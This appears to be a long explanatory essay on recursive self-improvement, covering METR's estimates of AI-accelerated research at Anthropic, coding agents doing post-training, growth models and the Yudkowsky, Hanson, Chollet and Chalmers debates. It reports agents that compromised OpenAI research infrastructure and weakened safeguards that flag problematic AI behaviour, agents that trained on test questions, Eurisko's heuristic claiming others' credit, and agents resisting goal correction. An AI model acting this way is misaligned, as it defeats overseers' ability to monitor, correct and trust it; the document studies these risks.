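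The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

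Mowshowitz argues that the scores of the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Adding the scores of unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend. A single jump would suggest that Anthropic had found one large improvement, whereas a steeper trend suggests that improvements are arriving more often.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, a simple reading is that AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and that the rate would now be about 1.2 without it. METR calls this share substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI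 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it had evidence it could not publish. METR also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

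Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

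The estimates for Anthropic are smaller for measures more closely tied to the quality of the finished model, falling from eight times as much code to perhaps four times as much output per researcher and about twice the rate of progress. They come from different months and methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern is what Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic reports that code review by its engineers has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

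### Agents that follow a plan but rarely change it

Post-training, one part of the loop, is the further training that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by coding agents to post-train small models, with each attempt limited to ten hours and one graphics processor.

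The analysis separates strategy (the choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages) from execution (everything else, such as fixing bugs, formatting data and adjusting settings). The agents were good at execution, and on average they improved on the raw models on all seven benchmarks. But they changed strategy between consecutive training experiments only 74 times out of 3,557, or 2.1 per cent. Their first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by training all the model's weights on example answers, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually trained only a small set of weights.

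To find out what was missing, Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code a journal for its results, a library of training advice and a second agent to evaluate its work. These additions raised its average score on three benchmarks from 33.3 to 48.6 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for the official post-trained version of the same model. Claude Code adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy.

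In another experiment, the researchers copied a run partway through and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. The copy beat the original run on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When they asked the agent only to reconsider its strategy, without naming an alternative, it kept the old one every time. The researchers chose both the moment and the new strategy, and tried this on one run per benchmark, so the result shows only that a better strategy was available in those runs.

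These experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 and one small model, so newer agents may be better at changing their approach. Lim and colleagues tried several newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but found them less reliable for the study because the agents' results varied widely or the agents trained the small model on the test questions.

### What the models rewrite and what people decide

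AI companies use their models to write and edit training code, including kernels, and to help produce training data and environments for the next model. The models do not directly edit the weights they are running on. A learning algorithm sets the successor's weights during training, much as in AlphaGo Zero. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had no influence over its own training code, a language model may have written some of the code, data and tests that shape its successor.

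People choose the goals of this work. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic finds that Claude is still weakest at choosing goals. People also control the computing budget, on which every experiment depends.

In the earlier cases, the fixed part was usually out of the system's reach. AZR, for example, could not edit its reward formulas. In an AI company, some agent could have permission to edit almost any piece of code, so what stays fixed depends on access controls and human review, which can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal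 coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Lenat had met a simpler version of this problem with Eurisko.

### Is there a "self" that improves?

Someone could object that none of this is self-improvement, because the model that writes the training code does not itself get better. The improvement appears in a different network with different weights, which many people and other models also helped to build.

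Recursive self-improvement requires each system to help produce a better improver, which can be a separate system. A model that helps build its successor does not itself change, but excluding it for that reason would also exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each parent edits a copy of itself and stays the same. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also did not require one system to persist throughout.

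If something does persist, it is the company's whole development process, including its people, code and computers. This answer is too broad, because any company that improves its own tools would count as improving itself, and engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. The question is then how much of the improvement comes from the AI models. METR estimates that they account for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though not of all Anthropic's progress.

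### How the results are judged, and whether they feed back

The evaluators range from very strong to fairly weak. A kernel can be checked for correctness and timed. For a new model, companies rely on benchmarks, human judgement and increasingly on other models. Claude judged the success of the coding sessions in Anthropic's data, and OpenAI used an AI classifier for the same purpose. One Claude model judging another is close to self-assessment, which is at the weak end of Chen and colleagues' ranking. Benchmarks carry a further risk, since the agents that trained on test questions could have raised the small model's score without making it more capable.

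Whether one improvement helps with the next depends on two links. The first is that a better model improves research. Anthropic's test with the training code, which resembles Dong and colleagues' frozen-copy comparison, is good evidence for this link. The second is that AI-assisted research produces a better model. The evidence for this link is weaker, because the newer models might have been nearly as good if people had built them with less AI help. No company has tested this by training two successors, one with AI assistance and one without. METR's estimate is the closest substitute for such a test.

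If both links hold, the process is recursive in the sense that Niu and colleagues use, even though no model edits its own weights and people take part at every stage. How far it will go is unclear. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's bottleneck analysis from the published report. The acceleration is only about a year old, which is too short a time to tell whether the rate of progress will keep rising or has settled at a higher level. That depends partly on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

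## What each kind of self-improvement requires, and how ability would grow

The seven cases differ in how much of itself each system can change and in whether anyone has shown that one change helps the system make the next. In the table, "meta-learners" covers RL², DiscoRL and the success-story algorithm.

| Case | What changes? | What makes the change? | What stays fixed? | What judges the result? | Does a change improve later changes? |
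|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | A learning rule that people wrote | The learning rule, the search and the training code | The rules of Go | Yes, through better practice games, but the learning rule never improves |
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights and its store of tasks | A learning rule that people wrote | The reward formulas, task types and checks | A Python interpreter, plus the solver's success rate | Weak evidence, through better practice tasks |
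| Meta-learners | The agent and its way of learning | A fixed outer algorithm, or the agent's own instructions | The outer algorithm, or the success criterion | Reward | One level up for RL² and DiscoRL; possible but not isolated for the success-story algorithm |
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics and slots | The heuristics, with Lenat's selection | The protected code and, in practice, the control loops | Simulated battles for fleets; Worth and Lenat for heuristics | In single instances, without measurement |
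| Gödel machine | Potentially all of its software | The machine itself | The clock and input memory | A formal proof | Possible in theory; nobody has built a complete one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents | The scaffold | Language-model agents | The model's weights, the tests and most search rules | Test suites and past human decisions | Yes, compared with a frozen original; no evidence of acceleration |
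| AI companies | The successor's weights, training code and data | Models and people together | Whatever people and access controls protect | Benchmarks, people and other models | Probably, over about a year so far |

Every case follows the same basic loop. Something produces a change, an evaluator guides or judges it, and the system keeps the result. In each case, people supplied the first evaluator. The cases differ in what a change can affect. Training AlphaGo Zero changes how it plays but not how it trains, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite the instructions it uses to find its next rewrite.

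However, systems that can change more of themselves have not shown stronger feedback. AlphaGo Zero could change very little of itself, yet each better network clearly improved the games that trained the next one. There are no results for the Gödel machine, which could change almost everything about itself.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally distinguishes learning from self-modification. It defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's whole history to its next action. A standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning responds differently to the same situation as it learns, but it follows a single policy throughout, because its code already determines its response to every possible history. An agent modifies itself only when one of its actions installs a different policy, as a Gödel machine does when it rewrites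 its code. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero never modifies itself. But the definition separates the two systems only because it counts a rewrite as an action, since the Gödel machine's starting code also determines which rewrites it will make after every possible history.

### Four requirements

Both kinds of self-improvement need an evaluator that is correct and takes little enough computation to use many times. AlphaGo Zero's designers tested each new network in 400 games. Between equally strong players, chance typically moves the result of 400 games by about 2.5 percentage points, so a score above 55 per cent is unlikely to be luck. If a rewrite raises a coding agent's true success rate from 50 to 53 per cent, and the old and new versions each attempt a separate set of 60 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 9 points, three times the real gain. Reducing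 that to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 tasks for each version. An agent that tests its rewrites on a few dozen tasks will therefore keep some useless changes and discard some good ones.

A self-rewriting system must also judge which version of itself will produce the best successors, and how hard the versions are to test depends on the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, whereas progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

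Self-rewriting also requires write access to the code that does the improving, which self-play does not need. This is the easiest requirement to meet, because a programmer can grant it, and Eurisko had it more than forty years ago. The same access may let the system modify its own evaluator.

The system must then understand that code well enough to edit it better than chance. AlphaGo Zero doesn't need this understanding because its loss varies smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can calculate which way to move each weight. Program code has no comparable gradient. Changing one character often stops a program from running, and it may be hard to tell from the failure which change would have helped. The success-story algorithm undid nearly all of its agent's self-modifications.

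Yampolskiy mentions an argument that recursive self-improvement faces a catch-22, since a program would need more than human ability to start it. The Darwin Gödel Machine weakens this argument, because it improved its scaffold using a 2024 language model that was far from superhuman. But the model had learned to program through ordinary training, under a learning rule that the agents could not change or rerun.

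Finally, a self-rewriting system's gains must help it improve itself as well as perform the task that produced them, whereas AlphaGo Zero's gains only had to help it play Go. Gains are most likely to carry over in this way when the task is close to the work of self-improvement, as AI research is. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI fully automates, partly because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. They also note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, so gains in AI research might not carry over to everything else.

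### Yudkowsky's equation and Hanson's objections

In December 2008, in an exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky described mathematically what recursion adds to a process of improvement. The process starts as a curve that depends on time:

y = F(t)

Adding a recursion turns it into

dy/dt = F(y)

so that the rate of growth depends on what the process has already achieved. Yudkowsky's main example was computer chips, whose speed had grown exponentially with the time that researchers spent on them. Suppose the researchers were themselves programs running on those chips. Faster chips would then let them do more work in each calendar year. If y is the total working time so far, dy/dt is the speed of the chips, which is F(y).

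With an exponential F, the equation becomes dy/dt = e^y. Its solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C. If chip speed doubles after every 18 months of working time, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky wanted to show how much feedback can change the shape of a curve, and did not expect this to happen, because physics limits computation.

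A logarithmic F gives dy/dt = log y. Yudkowsky remarked that when returns are this weak, the recursive version will be slower than the original, y = log t. Under his equation, that is true only for small values of y. A process that starts at y = 1 never grows, because log 1 is 0. From any higher starting point it grows without limit, though not explosively: dy/dt is 4.6 when y is 100 and 6.9 when y is 1,000. The original curve has almost stopped growing by the time y reaches 10.

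Yudkowsky also suggested testing for strong feedback by changing what a process has accumulated and seeing how much its speed changes. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chip speeds would double every 17 months instead of every 18. By contrast, simulated researchers who received chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast.

The same test helps with the seven cases. If someone put AlphaGo Zero's final network into the program on the first day of training, the practice games would be far better, but the learning rule would work no faster. The program's rating would rise more slowly than it had from random play, because the rating curve had already flattened by the end of training. A simple reading of METR's estimates implies that progress at Anthropic is about two thirds faster than it would be without AI assistance. That speedup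 is much larger than Yudkowsky's guess for Intel and much smaller than the one in his simulated laboratory.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was using two definitions of recursion. If the word means accelerating growth, whether any particular system would be recursive is an open question. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, many things qualify, and some of them do not accelerate. He also found the model extremely stark because it left out the usual elements of even the simplest economic growth models, and he asked what separates a "tremendous" influence on growth from a "fractional" one.

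Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, not something one system has or lacks. He added that most AIs would not take off. This reply answers the complaint about definitions better than the question about size. A speed-up of two thirds could be a large one-off benefit or the start of an acceleration, and we cannot tell which from his equation until someone measures F.

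### Self-rewriting can also level off

Yampolskiy's supercompiler speeds itself up by 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, then almost nothing, and ends up only about 1.24 times as fast as it began. It finishes the same optimisations sooner but gains no new ones. Yudkowsky compared it to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The income rises once, but it compounds only if the owner keeps reinvesting.

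A numerical example shows how hard it can be to tell growth paths apart early on. Four systems start with an ability of A = 1. One learns a single domain and follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling, here set at 10:

dA/dt = A(1 − A/10)

The other three improve themselves, and their growth depends on their ability:

dA/dt = A^q

The exponent q measures the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.4 if q is 0.5, by 2 if q is 1, and by 2.8 if q is 1.5.

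| Time | One-domain learner | Self-improver, q = 0.5 | Self-improver, q = 1 | Self-improver, q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 148 | Infinite since time 2 |

At time 0.5, ordinary measurement error could hide the differences. At time 1.9, the one-domain learner is still ahead of the weakest self-improver, although only the learner is approaching a ceiling. The record of faster progress at AI companies is short, so it may correspond to the early rows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats rapid growth as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvement has begun to amplify itself. Ability may grow quickly because a company has hired many people, and a self-amplifying process may start slowly.

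The self-improvers' ability can grow without limit only because the equation describing it doesn't include one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that subtracting a small term from the equation for exponential growth turns it into a logistic curve. The term hardly matters at first but eventually stops the growth. Ord therefore expects any real explosion to depart from the equation before reaching infinity, though ability might first grow by many orders of magnitude.

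Ord also identifies a kind of growth outside the A^q family. If dA/dt = A log A, ability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every time. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

Infinite growth in finite time also requires the improvement cycle to keep getting shorter. If each new system takes at least three months to build, a company can build at most four in a year, so ability at the end of the year is finite however large each step is. Self-play programs can update their weights many times an hour, and a coding agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes or hours. The cycle is much longer for a company that needs a new large training run for each generation, since Chan and colleagues estimate that such runs take three months or more. However, companies can also improve an existing model through further training.

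### Estimates of the returns to software research

Two opposing effects determine whether AI research would behave more like the q = 0.5 column or the q = 1.5 column. Better AI software lets the same computers do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines these effects in a single measure, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total research effort so far doubles.

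Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

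Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer. Even with this slowdown, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

This threshold matches the one in the growth example. In the economic model that Ord examines, the exponent q equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the same terms, r equals λ/β, so q and r both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

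Forethought cites a median estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in four other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for new capabilities and other gains that these figures miss, Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments. Within that final range, progress could either slow or accelerate.

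Later estimates disagree mainly about that correction. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

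Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's computing grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while the efficiency of language-model software grew by 1.1. With computing weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

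All these figures describe a period when computing was growing. If that growth stopped, extra AI researchers would increase only the third of the input that comes from labour. Ho and Whitfill's estimates would then shrink to a third of their size, all below 1.

The correction would be smaller if extra thinking could easily make up for missing experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats such easy substitution as a necessary condition for an intelligence explosion, and its baseline estimate meets that condition. But Chan and colleagues note that the limited data suggest the condition fails if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

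Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a further reason to doubt the higher figures. It puts software progress at around tenfold a year, well above the threefold rate behind some earlier estimates, which would raise r. However, some of that progress may come from using more computing power. In one comparison, modern transformers needed 6.3 times less computing power than LSTMs, an older type of network, at a small scale, and 26 times less at 30 times that scale. Most of the efficiency gain therefore appeared as companies trained larger models, without a new idea. The post concludes that a software-only explosion is less likely than its writer had thought, but still possible.

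A deeper weakness of these estimates is that they mostly treat better software as a way to run more AI researchers, not smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. They think experiments would help more than further analysis of past data, and suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much each group discovers. For now, the estimates do not show whether r is above or below 1 once computing power stops growing.

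### What happens to the goal

AlphaGo Zero cannot change its goal, because no move alters the rules that determine the winner. A self-rewriting system may be able to edit whatever measures its success, so its goal could also depend on which edits it makes.

Everitt and colleagues studied this choice in ideal agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. In their example, a highly intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface, and its goal is to earn reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest possible value.

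With invented numbers, suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win five of them. If it makes the change, it will stop trying and win none. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at the time. It values the change at 10 and leaving things alone at 5, so it makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now. It values both options at 5, so it may make the change by accident.
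- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how it will play afterwards. It values the change at 0 and leaving things alone at 5, so it keeps its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also be optimal by the original utility function. Their proof makes precise a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals. The tendency depends on the agent both judging changes by its current goal and predicting their effects.

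The Gödel machine meets the first condition by design. The second is harder to meet because the Löbian obstacle limits what the machine can prove about its successors. The theorem does not directly apply to language-model agents because they have no explicit utility function of this kind.

A preserved goal may also be a bad one. If the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with the information its utility function receives. The chess agent might keep its goal of earning reward but alter the chess program to give reward after a loss. Eurisko's H59 did something similar when it claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

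Small risks add up when a system rewrites itself many times. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would have to modify itself perhaps a billion times without altering its ultimate goals, and that testing could not ensure this, because the AI would later face conditions unlike those in the tests. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, they would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million.

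Hanson asked why people could not test and monitor such systems as they developed, and slow them down when necessary. The answer depends partly on how many changes there are and how quickly they come. Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety covers only one version of a program, so every rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspects that a slightly changed program would be easier to prove safe than an entirely new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents made their changes in runs of 80 to 200 rounds, few enough for people to inspect every version.

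## Arguments for treating the two as one process, and for keeping them apart

People who disagree about whether self-play is a form of recursive self-improvement usually agree about how AlphaGo Zero works, but not about which of its features matter. Their aims often differ too. Some want to show that an intelligence explosion has a working precedent, and others that feedback loops are ordinary and don't lead to one.

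### Training on one's own output

One online forum exchange about self-play contains both positions. The first participant held that self-play only generates data, and would not call it recursive self-improvement if an algorithm simply used that data to update the weights. The participant would see it differently if the AI noticed which ways of reasoning had won games and decided to remember them, or if it analysed its games, found weak spots and tested fixes.

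Another participant disagreed, for these reasons:

1. A process is recursive if it is a feedback loop that reinforces itself.
2. It is self-improvement if the training does not come from an external source.
3. Self-play meets both conditions, so it is a form of recursive self-improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post from June 2026, uses a similarly broad definition, in which a model attempts a task, gets feedback from its environment, reflects on it and learns, through changed weights or in some other way. On this basis, the post credits AlphaZero with showing that recursive self-improvement can work.

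Such definitions are too broad. An agent learning an Atari game also produces its own training examples, and as it improves, it reaches parts of the game it could not reach before. If that counts as recursive, the label gives no reason to expect an explosion, because it applies to many systems that have levelled off.

The second participant also argued that people would expect few things other than recursive self-improvement to produce superhuman ability without external training data. AlphaGo Zero did so with a fixed learning rule, so superhuman ability doesn't show whether a system rewrote its own methods. The participant acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero had plateaued, and described the whole case as a matter of semantic intuition.

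Calling self-play mere data generation understates what the data can do. Bailey and colleagues' Lean prover did worse when the component that wrote its problems could not learn.

### Weights as a program

Another argument for treating the two as one process is that a neural network's weights are a program, because they determine what a computer does with its inputs, as any program does. Self-play changes the weights, so a system that learns by self-play is rewriting its own program and does not differ in kind from one that rewrites its own code.

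In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) accept that a network's weights are its program but don't conclude that ordinary training is self-modification. They point out that in many traditional networks, gradient descent produces the program, which then stays fixed. They built a network that keeps changing its own weights while it runs.

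At each step, the network's table of weights, W, reads an input and produces an output, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The key selects what to change, and the query selects what to change it towards:

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

W′ = W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The functions φ and σ rescale numbers, and ⊗ combines two lists of numbers into a table the same shape as W. Suppose W returns 2 for the key and 5 for the query, and the rescaled learning rate is 0.5. In the simplest case, the update moves the value for the key halfway towards 5, to 3.5. W also produces the keys, queries and learning rates, so one change can affect how the network makes the next.

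Irie and colleagues compared the self-modifying network with DeltaNet, a similar design in which one set of weights stays fixed after training and programs another. DeltaNet did slightly better at learning to classify photographs from five examples of each class, with 62.7 per cent correct against 61.4. In another test, where the images switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, the self-modifying network scored 53.3 per cent on the photographs and DeltaNet 50.4. This advantage is modest, but one would expect it on a task that rewards changing how one adapts.

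The argument from weights treats two programs as one. AlphaGo Zero's weights are the program that chooses moves, and gradient descent is a separate program that changes them. The weights cannot edit gradient descent, and being changed by it does not amount to rewriting themselves. Irie and colleagues built a network whose weights do select their own changes, but the formula for applying those changes stays fixed and gradient descent sets the starting weights.

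The argument is stronger against the claim that changing code is recursive and changing weights is not. In their survey of self-improving agents, Ren and colleagues credit early work on self-modifying networks with moving self-modification into "a continuous program space". Such a network never edits source code, but it is closer to being recursive than a coding agent whose edits are always made by a frozen original. They also say that true self-improvement requires a system to explicitly inspect and rewrite its own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. Eurisko fits that description, but a network that changes itself through a few multiplications fits it less well.

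### Good's and Chalmers's argument from better designers

I. J. Good's argument needs only a machine that can design a better machine, by whatever method. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

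Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. For the second step, Chalmers argues that people will produce AI by a method they can easily extend. He gives machine learning as an example, because people could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation might not be easy to extend, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not necessarily more intelligent.

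The third step is an induction. If each system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, and can therefore create something significantly more intelligent than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The induction applies whether a system edits its own code or trains a new network. Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover both, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon taper off.

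This is a reason to ignore the distinction when forecasting, but not to count AlphaGo Zero as an early step in the series. The reason is clearer in Chalmers's more careful version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with some capacity G and defines G′(x) as the highest level of G in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if raising G by some factor always raises G′ by at least the same factor.

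Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a system with 110. That system has 1.1 times as much G as they do, so it can create a system with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. After 49 generations, G has risen more than a hundredfold. This matters only if other capacities that people care about, such as the ability to do science, rise with G.

Strength at Go is a poor candidate for G on both counts. Stronger networks helped AlphaGo Zero train better ones, but the gains shrank, and they brought no ability outside Go. Programming ability, one of Chalmers's candidates for G, is more promising, but in one ELITE run the first successful self-edit produced a far larger gain than the next four combined.

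Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the gains continue forever but total only about 21 per cent. He still finds proportionate returns plausible, partly because small differences between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what they design. This is thin evidence, because Turing also had an unusual education and unusual problems to work on.

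The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. The objection applies to the simple version of the argument, although Chalmers had noted there that the two might not go together. The version with G avoids the problem because it does not mention intelligence, but it does not identify a capacity that is self-amplifying, so someone still has to find one.

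### Chollet's argument that self-improving systems are common

François Chollet, an AI researcher, also treated self-improvement as one familiar process, but concluded that it would not lead to an explosion. Yudkowsky replied to his essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quoting much of it along the way. Chollet's main argument runs as follows:

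1. Recursively self-improving systems are all around us. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has more military means to expand, and money earns more money.
2. Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the rest of the world limit such systems to linear or S-shaped progress.
3. AI that helps to improve AI will be part of a larger system of this kind.
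4. An intelligence explosion will therefore not happen.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise if "recursive self-improvement" means any process with at least one positive feedback loop. He adds that such loops can differ enormously in speed, citing the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. He disputes the second premise by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially.

That is a good answer to the claim about linear progress, but it doesn't show that an explosion would follow. The economy, for example, has many feedback loops, yet it has usually grown by a few per cent a year. Yudkowsky also broadly accepts that recent progress in science has been linear, though he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single unified AI.

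Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, but could not run new physical experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. If human researchers instead got processors 1,000 times as fast, he would expect at most a fivefold speed-up. Both guesses allow for large bottlenecks, but the first is higher because he believes that researchers' thinking limits progress more than their computers do, which Chollet denies.

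AlphaGo Zero's rating curve has roughly the S-shape that Chollet expects, but the program passed every human player before the curve flattened. Yudkowsky argues more generally that a process with limits can still be dangerous, as a supernova is even though its heat is finite.

Chollet further argued that all intelligence is specialised, and cited Go programs as an example. Yudkowsky replied that some learners simply handle broader classes of problem than others. A very narrow one is Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

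(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. It can learn the bias of any coin, but it cannot detect that a sequence strictly alternates. AlphaGo Zero learns a broader class of problem than the rule does, and people learn a broader class still. Yudkowsky sees no sharp break between these cases. He suggests that human civilisation taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", and asks why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go.

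One obstacle is that science has no evaluator as exact and easy to apply as the rules of Go. The comparison is also about how general a learner is, which is separate from whether it is recursive. Laplace's rule never changes, however many tosses it is applied to, and a far more general learner could also follow a fixed rule.

### Yudkowsky's case for a separate category

Yudkowsky made his main argument for a separate category nine years earlier, in a 2008 post also called *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He divides the causes of progress into five levels. The lowest is the object level, which is a particular problem, such as building a bridge. Next come knowledge, such as an understanding of gravity, and metaknowledge, which covers ways of making discoveries, such as the scientific method. The cognitive level consists of the algorithms that do the thinking, and the metacognitive level is whatever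 built those algorithms. Natural selection built them in people, and a team of programmers at first builds them in an AI.

His argument then has four steps:

1. Human inventions such as farming and science changed what people knew and how they worked, but did not redesign the brain.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI could treat its own cognitive algorithms as a problem to solve. If it used algorithm X to store memories and found a better one, it could switch to the better one.
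3. The AI would then be doing the work of its own designer, which creates a feedback loop that earlier progress lacked.
4. Earlier trends are therefore a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

A reader named Pearson objected to the idea that human brains had stayed constant, pointing out that brains grow new cells and that people born blind who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that "constant brains" meant brains with constant "adaptation-algorithms", such as a rule for rewiring through reinforcement.

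By that standard, AlphaGo Zero was constant too, because its learning rule never changed. RL² is harder to classify because its outer algorithm stays constant while its network acquires a second, faster learning rule. Whether RL² counts as constant depends on which of the two rules one considers.

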